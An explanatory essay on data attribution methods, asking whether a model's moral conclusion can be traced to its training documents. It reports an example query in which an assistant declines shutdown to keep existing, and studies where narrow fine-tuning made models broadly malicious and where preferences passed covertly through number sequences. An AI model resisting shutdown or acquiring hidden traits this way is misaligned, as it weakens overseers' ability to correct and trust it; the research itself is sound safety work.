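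The influence was not evenly spread, however. The highest scores followed a power law, in which the number of sequences above a threshold falls by a constant factor each time the threshold doubles. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Anthropic's research summary, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), places this distribution between dependence on a handful of examples and an even spread over millions. But in a scan of 5 million sequences, the top 1 per cent is still 50,000 sequences. Grosse and colleagues suspect that their figures understate the concentration, because they counted only positive scores, some of which may be noise that negative scores would cancel.

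A power law also makes it risky to generalise from a partial scan. For some queries, the fitted distribution had such a heavy tail that its standard deviation was infinite. The shutdown query described below is one of these. If its fit held across a corpus 100 times as large as the scan, the highest score in the corpus would typically be at least seven times the highest in the scan.

The paper prints example sequences with their scores for both the smallest and the largest model, and in each of these five cases the score is lower for the larger model:

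| Query | Score, 810 million parameters | Score, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant rejects a trade between helpfulness and harmlessness | 0.681 | 0.126 |
| A parody about Canada's prime minister | 2.570 | 0.096 |
| A word problem about selling clips | 0.411 | 0.081 |
| How economists measure inflation | 0.122 | 0.055 |
| A search algorithm in code | 0.149 | 0.015 |

Five selected examples can't establish a trend, and some of these sequences were not the highest-scoring ones. But if larger models rely less on any single sequence, low influence scores will become more common as models grow, wherever their conclusions come from.

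Grosse and colleagues found what looks like redundancy when the 52-billion-parameter model completed the opening line of *Anna Karenina*. The 100 most influential sequences all contained nearly identical passages, so the model had almost certainly learned the line from copies of it. Yet the top sequence scored only 0.009, probably because the model had seen the line so often that one more copy could hardly raise the probability it gave the line. A cut-off of 0.01 would have ruled out every copy as a source, although the ranking correctly placed them at the top. Matching passages also ranked at the top for the other famous quotations they tried, six in all, which is good evidence that a ranking can find redundant sources when they share the answer's wording.

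Sources that share only a theme with an answer are harder to recognise. In the shutdown query, an assistant declines to be switched off because it would prefer to keep existing and learning. The small model's top sequences shared short strings such as "continue existing" with the answer, and one was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. The large model's top sequences included a scene in which astronauts say goodbye to the lonely computer Hal, a story about a man close to death in the desert, and a comic dialogue between the parts of a chronically ill body. All three involve a struggle to keep going. Someone listing the answer's likely sources in advance might have thought of Hal, but probably not of the other two.

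Influential documents can also be in a different language from the query. Grosse and colleagues translated the shutdown query into Korean and Turkish, then measured how much the ten English sequences with the most influence on the English version influenced the translations. These sequences had almost no influence in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. Removing every Korean text about a moral question might therefore leave a large model's Korean answer unchanged.

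The scores were surprisingly sensitive to word order. Grosse and colleagues made up the fact that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and used the name as the answer to be predicted. Training sentences that put the name last scored high in many different wordings. Sentences that put it first scored much lower, and deleting everything but the name did not change their score, so that score came from the name alone. In a translation example, putting the Mandarin before the English cut the score from 0.116 to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

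This sensitivity to word order could hide a document that states a moral conclusion outright. In a query about promises to animals, the promise comes first, followed by the verdict being measured. An essay containing the sentence "You must keep your word, even to a dog" puts the verdict first, and might score close to zero for that reason. Grosse and colleagues stress that their result concerns influence functions, which cover only small changes around the final parameters. During training, a model might still learn something from one word order and apply it to another in ways the scores don't capture.

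### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of influence function to compare how models recall facts with how they reason. They studied two models made by Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on 40 factual answers and 40 worked solutions to simple mathematical problems, such as finding the slope between two points.

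They then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question:

| Type of question | Answer found, 7 billion parameters | Answer found, 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the 5 million documents found answers to individual steps in documents outside the 500 ranked most influential. A document can therefore contain part of a solution and still have little measured influence on the model's solution.

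The influential documents for reasoning questions tended to show a procedure. For the slope problems, documents that explained the method in code or mathematics were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. A document's influence on one problem also predicted its influence on other problems of the same type with different numbers. Factual questions mostly lacked this correlation, as did control questions that resembled the mathematical ones but required no reasoning.

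If moral reasoning works similarly, the promise conclusion could come mainly from documents that argue that reliance creates obligations in other settings, such as employment or friendship. Each document would influence many moral conclusions, perhaps only slightly. But Ruis and colleagues tested only mathematics, where a model can apply a method mechanically to new numbers, and they say that other kinds of reasoning need separate study.

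Ruis and colleagues found mixed evidence that influence is diffuse. Individual documents generally had less influence per nat of answer for reasoning than for facts, which fits the idea that the models drew on more general material for reasoning. Yet in the larger model, the top-ranked documents held a larger share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts. Ruis and colleagues suggest this may be because a model needs to see a fact many times to memorise it, but they also say the difference may be noise. So each document's influence can be small even when the total is unevenly spread.

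The sample is a bigger source of uncertainty. Its 5 million documents contained about 2.5 billion tokens, a fraction of the pretraining data, and the study left out fine-tuning. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models may instead have relied on rare documents that the sample missed. They consider this unlikely, partly because the documents they found were so relevant and partly because simple subtraction and multiplication are common.

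A more recent experiment supports the idea that procedures matter, though it didn't use attribution. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) added short texts to models' prompts and found that strategies and solution plans generally improved performance more than definitions and theorems. On one set of difficult science questions, facts helped somewhat more. The experiment tested what helps a trained model when it answers, so it is only indirect evidence about what the model learned from.

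### Scoring documents in groups

Scoring documents in groups would solve both problems if investigators could score the groups accurately and knew which documents belonged together. The usual group score is the sum of the members' influences. This sum fails, for example, in a model with one parameter θ, the log-odds that the promise binds. Fifty identical essays each add a loss of log(1 + e^−θ), and a penalty of θ²/2 pulls θ towards zero. Training gives θ = 2.82, or a probability of 94 per cent. The table compares the results of retraining with the sum of the influence estimates.

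| Essays removed | Change in θ after retraining | Sum of influence estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.016 | −0.015 |
| 5 | −0.081 | −0.077 |
| 25 | −0.53 | −0.39 |
| 45 | −1.64 | −0.69 |
| 50 | −2.82 | −0.77 |

The estimate for removing one essay is almost perfect, but the sum of the estimates for all fifty captures only 27 per cent of the effect of removing them together. Each remaining essay matters more as others are removed, and the influence formula does not account for this.

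In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found the same tendency in real data. They used logistic regression on five datasets and removed 1,700 groups from each, ranging from 0.25 to 25 per cent of the training examples. Many groups consisted of similar examples, which should make the sums least accurate. The predicted and actual effects still had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, even where the errors in size were large. The sums could therefore show which groups mattered most, at least in these simple models.

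The sums also underestimated the actual effects in nearly all settings, so Koh and colleagues suggest treating them as an approximate lower limit. A certificate needs an upper limit because it has to rule out a large effect. Koh and colleagues also constructed counterexamples, so neither the high correlation nor the underestimation is guaranteed.

Group influence estimates are less accurate for neural networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reported fairly accurate group estimates for small networks, though the estimates got worse as the groups grew. For an 18-layer image classifier trained on handwritten digits, the estimates' correlations with retraining results were only 0.01 to 0.21.

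Researchers have tried to correct the sums for interactions between documents. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) added a second-order term and found that it helped most when more than a third of the data was missing, in a test of logistic regression on a small dataset about flowers. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the linear estimate of how the parameters shift but allow the query to respond to the shift in a curved way. If u is the sum of the group's gradients after multiplication by the inverse Hessian, their estimate of the effect of removing the group is

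(1/N) ∇f · u + (1/2N²) uᵀ H_f u,

where H_f is the matrix of second derivatives of the query f. The second term contains a contribution from every pair of documents, so it can register that two of them push the model in the same direction. In six tests on small models, this estimate matched the ranking from retraining substantially better than the ordinary sum did.

But the correction would not improve the estimate for the fifty essays if the query is the log-odds θ. That query is linear in the parameter, so H_f is zero and the second term vanishes. The error comes from the estimated shift in the parameter, which Heo and colleagues leave linear. They argue that nonlinear estimates of that shift are unstable in neural networks.

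*GRASP* (Min, Chen and Li, 2026) tested group predictions for pretraining by repeatedly retraining a 50-million-parameter model on different subsets of a 10-billion-token pool of web text. Its method lowers a group's predicted value when the documents in the group are too similar. Averaged over five benchmarks, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the results, compared with 0.17 for TracIn and 0.12 for TRAK. Accounting for interactions seems to help, but a correlation of 0.36 is far too low to certify anything. The method also calculates its scores from the model's last layer. Grosse and colleagues found that the upper layers mostly pick up shared wording while the middle layers pick up shared themes, so the method could easily miss the kind of abstract influence that a moral conclusion might depend on.

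### Who chooses the groups?

Retraining without a group of documents avoids these estimation errors, but someone has to choose the group first. The 365 million passages in the English C4 collection can form more than 10³⁶³ different groups of fifty. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes the usual shortcut of scoring documents separately and taking the highest-scoring ones, and notes that this ignores interactions between documents. If the scores are exact leave-one-out effects, the shortcut cannot identify the fifty redundant essays, because each one scores zero, no higher than an irrelevant document.

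The alternative is to choose documents by their content. *Rewriting History* (2025), a study of how changes to training data affect a model's knowledge, can select documents for a simple fact by finding those where two names occur together. For complex questions that may involve abstract concepts, it has to rely on search methods and the hypothesis that they find the documents that matter. A search for texts about promises to animals would probably miss an essay on why employers should keep their word to employees.

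An investigator could also divide the whole corpus into groups in advance, for example by website, and retrain without each group in turn. This covers every document, but different groups can still contain redundant documents. If the fifty essays are spread over ten websites, a model retrained without one of those websites still learns the conclusion from the other nine. If the investigator instead divides the corpus by topic and all fifty essays fall under "promises", the model no longer reaches the conclusion when retrained without that topic.

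*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) addresses this problem by fitting predictors to the results of training on different combinations of groups of training data. In one test with 24 groups, the predictors had to estimate the effect of removing a single group and of removing every group that supplied a required piece of information. With 1,024 observations, one of the new predictors had the lowest error of ten types for joint removal, while another type was best for single groups. A smaller test involved finding sets of three groups that acted together. With 160 observations, the new predictor scored about 0.75 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.28 to 0.36 for a more conventional regression. With 48 or 64 observations, the conventional regression did better.

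Given enough training runs, such predictors could detect that ten websites all supply the same argument. But they work only with the groups they are given. If each of the 24 groups contained two or three of the fifty essays, an investigator would have to remove all 24 groups, which make up the entire corpus, before the conclusion disappeared.

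## Can a model learn a conclusion that no document states?

In the promise example, no training document states that a promise to an animal is binding, but the model may still have learned this conclusion from its data. Text is direct evidence for a conclusion or pattern if it states or contains it, and indirect evidence if it only helps the model learn it. Experiments on grammar, hidden facts, bad advice and strings of numbers show that models can learn a great deal that their training data never states.

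### Grammar from indirect evidence

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used attribution to look for indirect evidence about grammar. They trained five small language models (67 million parameters each) on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia, varying only the random starting values. They tested 15 grammatical patterns using pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, and counted how often a model gave the correct sentence the higher probability.

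For each pattern and model, they ranked every training sentence with EK-FAC influence functions. The query used the loss log(1 + e^−m), where m is the margin between the correct sentence and the incorrect one. This loss changes most when the model gets a pair wrong or only just right. They then used hand-written rules to filter out sentences containing the pattern itself. They removed the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences that were left, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus, and retrained each model from the same starting values on the remaining data in the same order. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

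Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences did, for every pattern in every model. The extra loss, averaged over the five models, ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. For five patterns the corpus held enough direct evidence for another comparison, in which Dai and colleagues removed 60,000 random sentences that did contain the pattern:

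| Test sentence (incorrect form in brackets) | Accuracy, full corpus | Random sentences removed | Indirect evidence removed | Direct evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dress (dresses) crumples | 92.6% | 93.1% | 89.9% | 92.3% |
| Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer (suffers) | 73.6% | 76.5% | 64.2% | 69.1% |
| A sketch of lights doesn't (don't) appear | 90.1% | 90.1% | 80.4% | 90.0% |
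| Jeffrey's sons are insulted (smiled) by Tina | 86.9% | 86.6% | 80.8% | 84.0% |
| No man has revealed more than (at least) 5 forks | 74.6% | 72.5% | 40.1% | 71.3% |

This result is a warning about attribution, but also a success for it. The method found sentences that mattered without a description of what indirect evidence would look like. Choosing sentences by the words they shared with the test pairs worked much less well. For 13 of the 15 patterns, removing those sentences left accuracy within 2 points of where removing random sentences left it. Many of the influential sentences contained part of the relevant structure. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helps a model match "themselves" to a plural subject in a more complicated sentence. The indirect evidence was also fairly specific to each pattern, since removing it for one pattern lowered accuracy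 on another by a median of only 0.3 points.

Dai and colleagues chose the indirect sentences for their high influence and the direct ones at random, so the table doesn't show that indirect evidence matters more than direct evidence. They also left the direct evidence in the corpus when they removed the indirect evidence, so their experiment doesn't show that a model can learn a pattern without any direct evidence. For that claim, they rely on an earlier study by Patil and colleagues, who filtered out all the direct evidence for each pattern and found that accuracy usually fell only modestly.

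Direct evidence made up at most 34 per cent of the 60,000 most influential sentences for any pattern, but this figure depends heavily on the cut-off. Ten patterns had fewer than 60,000 direct sentences in the whole corpus, and three of these had fewer than 400, too few to fill even 1 per cent of the places. When direct evidence exists, it often ranks near the top. It made up the majority of the 100 most influential sentences for four patterns, and reached 90 per cent for one of them.

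Some of the evidence treated as indirect contained the pattern in question. The filter for agreement between words like "those" and their nouns matched only nouns on a fixed list, so it let through a sentence about competing with "those products". Dai and colleagues did not check a sample by hand, so they don't know how often the filter missed such sentences. A filter for moral statements would have the same weakness, because a search for promises to animals could easily miss "He gave the mare his word".

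Another puzzle is that accuracy on some patterns fell far below 50 per cent, in one case from 55 to 6. A model that had only lost a pattern would probably guess, but these models consistently chose the wrong sentence. Removing the sentences with the most positive influence may have left behind the ones that push the other way. If so, an investigator who removed the documents most favourable to a moral conclusion might reverse the conclusion by unbalancing the data, even if no small set of documents had taught it.

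### Facts inferred across documents

A model can follow a grammatical rule without being able to state it, so grammar is only a loose analogy for a moral conclusion. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could state a fact that they could learn only by combining documents. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements giving the distance and direction between well-known cities and five places identified only by labels such as "City 50337". One distance puts a place on a ring around a known city, and three exact distances are usually enough to fix the point. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the labelled place, so that no single statement would reveal the location.

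After training on about 5,000 statements per place, the models named the right city 56 per cent of the time on average. They also gave the right local food a 57 per cent probability when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. The fine-tuning documents contained only distances and directions, so the models must have combined them with geography and food facts from pretraining. An investigator who scored only one of these datasets would have missed the other's contribution.

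A second task used coins, and each training document showed only the results of individual flips. The models had to tell a coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time from one that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. A single head multiplies the odds for the 80 per cent coin by only 8/7, and telling the coins apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models were not very accurate in absolute terms, but the researchers could tell from the models' answer probabilities which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4. The task makes influence diffuse by design, since one flip more or less should hardly matter.

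Treutlein and colleagues emphasise that the ability was unreliable. When they removed the labels and trained models on the outputs of two unnamed functions, the models did better than the baseline at identifying the functions but still performed poorly. A moral principle scattered through pretraining text resembles this harder task, because nothing marks the relevant documents as belonging together. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were given, and both models are now old. The researchers repeated only one of the five tasks on an open model, Llama 3, with similar results.

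*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends the idea to inferences across stages of training, in which models use facts from earlier training data to interpret later examples. It also describes research in which models absorbed more from sources that other training examples had shown to be reliable. A document that teaches a model which writers to trust can therefore contribute to a moral conclusion without discussing morality. The data plays a part in such inferences, whether or not they count as new.

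### Narrow training that changes moral answers

A hidden city's identity can be worked out from a list of distances by geometry, but fine-tuning can also change a model's moral behaviour in ways that its examples do not strictly imply. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which was the first demonstration of emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise when Betley and colleagues used secure code, or when their examples presented the insecure code as educational. So the model seems to have responded to what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, not just to the code.

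*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to wrong advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. One model, fine-tuned on wrong advice about cars, suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly, although its fine-tuning examples contained nothing about robbing banks.

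The model's pretraining probably supplied what the examples left out. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features, and found a feature they interpret as a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. They suggest that training on bad advice may draw on a representation the model already has. Training on just 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

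Later studies found a similar effect in other models. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to 27, 35 and 27 per cent of unrelated prompts, respectively. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models pretrained on different text about AI. The text affected how the models behaved at first, but all four became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. If a developer fine-tuned a model this way, a search of its pretraining documents could miss what changed its answers.

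The evidence about moral opinions is less consistent. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gave models a questionnaire about five kinds of moral concern, including harm, fairness and respect for authority. After training on insecure code, most models gave higher ratings to the concerns they had previously ranked lower, so their ratings differed less from one concern to another. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models misaligned by training on trivia moved towards the opposite moral position. Its results for models trained on code were inconsistent, which the paper attributes partly to ambiguous questions. Training on insecure code therefore seems able to change a model's moral answers, but not always in the direction that "misalignment" suggests.

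Attribution can find the fine-tuning examples that contribute most to emergent misalignment, even when every example is harmful. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45 per cent of its answers misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the fifth scored as most influential lowered it to about 40 per cent, and removing the fifth scored as least influential raised it to almost 55 per cent.

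But low-scoring examples could still misalign a model. When Paulo and colleagues trained on only 5 per cent of the examples, the misalignment rate was between about 20 and 60 per cent, depending on which examples they kept. Misaligned answers had been very rare before fine-tuning. Redundancy among the examples would explain why low-scoring ones can still have this effect. Only the bottom 1 per cent, repeated to keep the amount of training constant, had almost no effect.

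Other methods find harmful examples far more accurately in some settings. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues hid a small number of harmful examples in an ordinary fine-tuning set. For one model, only about 6 of the 100 examples ranked highest by standard influence functions were harmful, compared with nearly all 100 for the paper's own method, RepT. RepT compares training and test examples by their internal representations and by how those representations would have to change to produce the reply. This works well when the source resembles the output, but it is less clear how well it would work if, for example, bad car advice had led to a remark about robbing banks.

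### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In some cases, even a careful reader could not find the source. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, one model picks up a trait from another through text that has no apparent connection to that trait. The original study covered preferences for animals and general misalignment.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated and extended the experiment. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal or person and had it continue sequences of random numbers. After filtering the results so that only correctly formatted numbers remained, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, the "student", on 10,000 of these sequences. A control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the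 instruction.

In one case, the student of a teacher that preferred Donald Trump named him in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with about 0.06 per cent for the control student. A simple classifier could barely distinguish the number sequences of a teacher that preferred pandas from the control sequences. But the effect varied widely. Some students became less likely to name the target animal, and Ministral 8B, one of the three models tested, showed almost no effect. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in eight further tasks, but not for every preference. In summarisation, a preference for whales transferred almost perfectly, while one for giraffes did not transfer at all.

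Researchers disagree about how fragile subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depended on the size of the LoRA adapter and disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters. It also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when the system prompt matched the one in training, but in only 13 per cent without a system prompt, close to the original 9 per cent.

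*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer when all the parameters of a small model were trained. It also found transfer between models with different starting values, pretraining data and architectures, though this was usually much weaker. Among students that beat every control, the median increase in the target animal's probability was 35 points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when both the starting values and the order of the pretraining data differed. Transfer therefore doesn't require LoRA, but the strongest transfer still requires closely related models.

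Some of the signal comes from how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared with the same frequencies, and in one family of models this preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the effect. In another of their experiments, the student wrote its own continuations of ordinary web text, the researchers screened out mentions of the animal, and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next token. The student still picked up the teacher's preference. This result is more troubling for anyone looking for a source document, because a method that scores documents could at best credit text that the student wrote itself.

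Attribution might detect influence that a reader would miss, because it doesn't depend on what a text appears to be about. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models and three animals for each. The number sequences were ranked by their estimated influence on the preference for the animal, and students trained on the highest-ranked tenth were compared with students trained on the lowest-ranked tenth. When the attribution method EK-FAC was used for the ranking, the two groups of students differed clearly for some pairs of model and animal, but for three of the nine pairs the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

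Scoring individual tokens worked better, but in some cases the tokens with the most negative scores passed on the preference about as strongly as those with the most positive scores. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for when the method worked. An investigator who ruled out tokens with low or negative scores would have missed some of the tokens that passed on the preference.

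None of these experiments showed a specific moral claim spreading, so it is uncertain whether "a promise to an animal binds" could spread this way. But general sympathy for animals is closer to the traits that did spread, and it could change a model's conclusion in a borderline case.

### What scores for pretraining documents leave out

Moral content can also enter after pretraining, by several routes that scores for pretraining documents leave out:

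- Fine-tuning examples can change a model's answers on subjects that they never mention, as emergent misalignment shows.
- Written principles can shape training without appearing in it. A developer might instruct one model to follow a set of principles while it writes example replies, then train another model only on those replies. The teachers in the subliminal learning experiments received their instructions in the same way, and the students never saw them.
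- Human ratings can pass on a moral preference that no text argues for.
- Reward models learn to predict the ratings and then score new replies. They are usually language models themselves, so they can also bring in moral content from their own pretraining.
- Model-written text can carry over views from the model that wrote it. Tracing those views to their origin means examining a second model's training data as well.

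Attribution already works to some extent within the fine-tuning stage, but joining the stages is much harder. Paulo and colleagues calculated gradients only for the adapter they trained, so their scores do not cover the documents that shaped the rest of the model. In principle, a method that differentiates through training could continue from fine-tuning back into pretraining, because the calculation does not require every step to use the same data or loss. To do this, MAGIC would need computation equivalent to several complete pretraining runs for each query. SOURCE could use less computation by treating each stage as a separate segment, but it would still need saved checkpoints, and its approximation would still introduce errors.

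Reinforcement learning raises another problem, because the model writes the text it learns from. Suppose that it gives reply y to prompt x and receives reward r, while its average reward is b. A simple training step changes the parameters by η(r − b)∇log p(y | x), where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, this changes the query f by

η(r − b) ∇f · ∇log p(y | x).

This formula scores a reply the way gradient similarity scores a document. If a reply in favour of keeping a promise to a dog gets a reward of 0.9 and the average is 0.5, the training step makes that reply more likely, and the formula estimates how far the step also moves the verdict on other animals. But the formula credits the model's own reply, although the moral preference is expressed by the reward. To trace the preference further, an investigator would have to estimate how each human rating affected the reward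 model, and then how the reward model affected every score it gave. Even that calculation holds the replies fixed, whereas a model trained with different rewards would soon write different ones.

Reinforcement learning can change moral behaviour. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for giving inaccurate answers, and in many subjects it became broadly misaligned. A reward contains much less information than an example reply, so the model must have supplied most of the content itself.

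The mathematics of reinforcement learning can help construct the query used in attribution. Paulo and colleagues needed a query for misalignment in general, not for a particular sentence. They sampled ten replies to each question, had another model score them, and weighted the gradient of each reply's log-probability by how far above or below the average its score was. In the promise example, a judge could give a reply 1 if it concludes that the promise binds and 0 if it does not. The query would then capture the verdict regardless of wording, and would also reflect the difference between a firm answer and a noncommittal one.

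### How the verdict on the promise could have arisen

The same verdict could have come from any of these routes, and an investigator would need a different check for each:

| Route | How it could lead to "the promise binds" | What an investigator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining documents | The model combines essays on promises and reliance with descriptions of dogs that rely on people | Influence scores for the verdict and, separately, for the reasons |
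| Fine-tuning examples | Conversations about debts and appointments make the model more conscientious in general | Scores for the fine-tuning examples, then retraining from the pretrained model |
| Written principles | A model that writes example replies has instructions to consider every creature affected | The developer's records, because the instructions may not be in the training data |
| Human ratings | Raters prefer replies that are kind to animals | The verdict before and after reinforcement learning, and the ratings themselves |
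| Reward model | It gives warm replies higher scores than the raters would have given them | Its scores for matched replies that reach opposite verdicts |
| Model-written text | A model that is fond of animals writes apparently unrelated training text | Records of which model wrote the text, and token scores with a known miss rate |

A developer who saved the model after each training stage can start by measuring the verdict in each version. If the margin between "binds" and "does not bind" is −1 after pretraining, −0.8 after fine-tuning and +3 after reinforcement learning, the verdict changed during reinforcement learning, but the earlier documents may still have played a part.

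Suppose the margin is −3 without either the essays on reliance or the ratings that favour kindness to animals, −1 with only one of them, and +3 with both. In the pretrained model, which has not been trained on the ratings, the essays raise the margin by 2 and leave the verdict at "does not bind". In the finished model, removing the essays lowers the margin by 4 and reverses the verdict, and so does removing the ratings instead. Testing the essays only in the pretrained model would therefore show half their effect on the final margin. Because the verdict changes only once the ratings are added, an investigator who looked only at the timing of that change would credit the ratings alone.

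## If every document scores low, is the conclusion new?

If an investigator scores the documents from every stage of training against the verdict on the promise and none scores high, the model may have reached a new conclusion. But the method may also have missed a source, or the model may hold a very common belief, have inferred the conclusion from many premises, or have given a nearly random answer.

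### Why every document might score low

Attribution methods can miss real sources. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented facts so that they would know every source. TRAK recovered about 90 per cent of the sources when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10 per cent when each appeared in 50.

A source can also score low because it has a different format from the query. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, put questions from each of five benchmarks, on subjects such as trivia, arithmetic and code, into seven answer formats, such as true/false and four-option multiple choice. They compared the gradients of the resulting examples on a noise-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Similarity was about 0.4 between sets on different subjects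 in similar formats, but about zero between the same questions in clearly different formats. The experiment covered only fine-tuning examples and plain gradient similarity, so the result may not carry over to pretraining documents or to methods that correct for curvature. If it does, an essay that argues for the conclusion could score near zero when the query is a one-word verdict.

Very common beliefs score low for a different reason. When the query is the log-probability of a one-token answer, Yu and colleagues point out that its gradient is

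∇ log p = (1 − p) ∇ log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability of the answer. As the model becomes certain, the factor 1 − p goes to zero. If the gradient of the log-odds is the same in both cases, every document's score is 500 times smaller for an answer with a probability of 0.999 than for one with a probability of 0.5. The ranking doesn't change, but a fixed cut-off could clear every document. The same factor shrinks the gradients of training sentences that the model already predicts well, and that does change the ranking.

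This may be why *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* found that fewer of the top-ranked passages stated the fact being traced when that fact was extremely common, though some of those test questions were also ambiguous. A model's most conventional moral views, such as that it is wrong to torture people for fun, could therefore have some of the lowest scores. An investigator can partly check for this by using the log-odds instead. When Yu and colleagues used the log-odds for both the query and the documents, and counted only each document's highest-scoring tokens, the share of sources they recovered rose by 35 to 72 percentage points.

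When a model infers a conclusion from many premises, each premise has only a small share of the influence, but if there are few premises, one can still rank high. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing*, the top passage for a question about one man's native language gave only his birthplace, Amsterdam, which supports the answer "Dutch" without stating it.

A random answer may have no source worth finding. If the model gives "binds" a probability of 0.52 and "does not bind" 0.48, it could easily have given the opposite verdict, and repeating the question several times would show this. A confused answer is harder to recognise because it can be the same every time. The model in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing* correctly gave Addis Ababa as the place where Alemayehu Shumye died, but the top-ranked passage was about a professor in California with the same first name. The paper suggests that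 in such cases the answer is a guess based on associations between names and nationalities. Similarly, a model could give a warm answer to any question that mentions a dog.

### A new conclusion can score high

Whether documents score high and whether any of them states the conclusion are separate questions, so there are four combinations. The examples here are invented:

| | A document states the conclusion | No document states the conclusion |
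|---|---|---|
| Some document scores high | The model repeats one eccentric essay's claim that people owe an apology to furniture they sell | The model reaches a new conclusion with a form of argument it learned from a logic textbook |
| Every document scores low | The model says that torturing people for fun is wrong, as thousands of documents do | The model combines premises from many essays and concludes that a promise to an animal binds |

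The logic textbook shows why a high score doesn't rule out a new conclusion. Suppose the book taught the model to argue by cases, and the model reasons that the animal either relies on the promise or does not, and that the verdict is the same either way. If a model trained without the book goes wrong halfway through this argument, the book has a large leave-one-out effect, although it contains nothing about promises or animals. It would have helped the model just as much to reach the opposite verdict from different premises.

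Something similar happens in mathematics. Ruis and colleagues found that one of the most influential documents for slope problems was a JavaScript function that works out the equation of a line. It contains the method but none of the answers. Material from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared among the most influential documents for reasoning questions about ten times as often as its share of the data would predict.

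An investigator could test whether the textbook supplied the conclusion or only the form of argument by scoring it against arguments on unrelated subjects. If it scores as high for an argument about taxes as for the one about promises, it probably supplied the form. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the book and the model's answer might instead share only a layout, such as numbered premises followed by "therefore". Rewriting the model's argument as ordinary prose and scoring the book again would help to distinguish a shared form of argument from a shared layout.

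### How much should low scores change anyone's mind?

Suppose that 5 per cent of the conclusions an investigator examines were not learned from the data, in whichever sense the investigator has chosen. Every document scores low for 90 per cent of those, and the rest are like the textbook case. But every document also scores low for 65 per cent of the conclusions that the model did learn. These numbers are invented. Among 2,000 conclusions, 100 were not learned, and 90 of these have low scores everywhere. The other 1,900 were learned, and 1,235 of these have low scores everywhere too. The probability that a conclusion with low scores was not learned is therefore

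90 / (90 + 1,235) ≈ 6.8 per cent.

The search has raised the probability that the conclusion is new from 5 per cent to only 6.8 per cent, which barely justifies the computation. If only 5 per cent of learned conclusions had low scores everywhere, there would be 95 such conclusions instead of 1,235, and the probability would rise to about 49 per cent. That would be a useful result, but the conclusion would still be slightly more likely to be learned than new.

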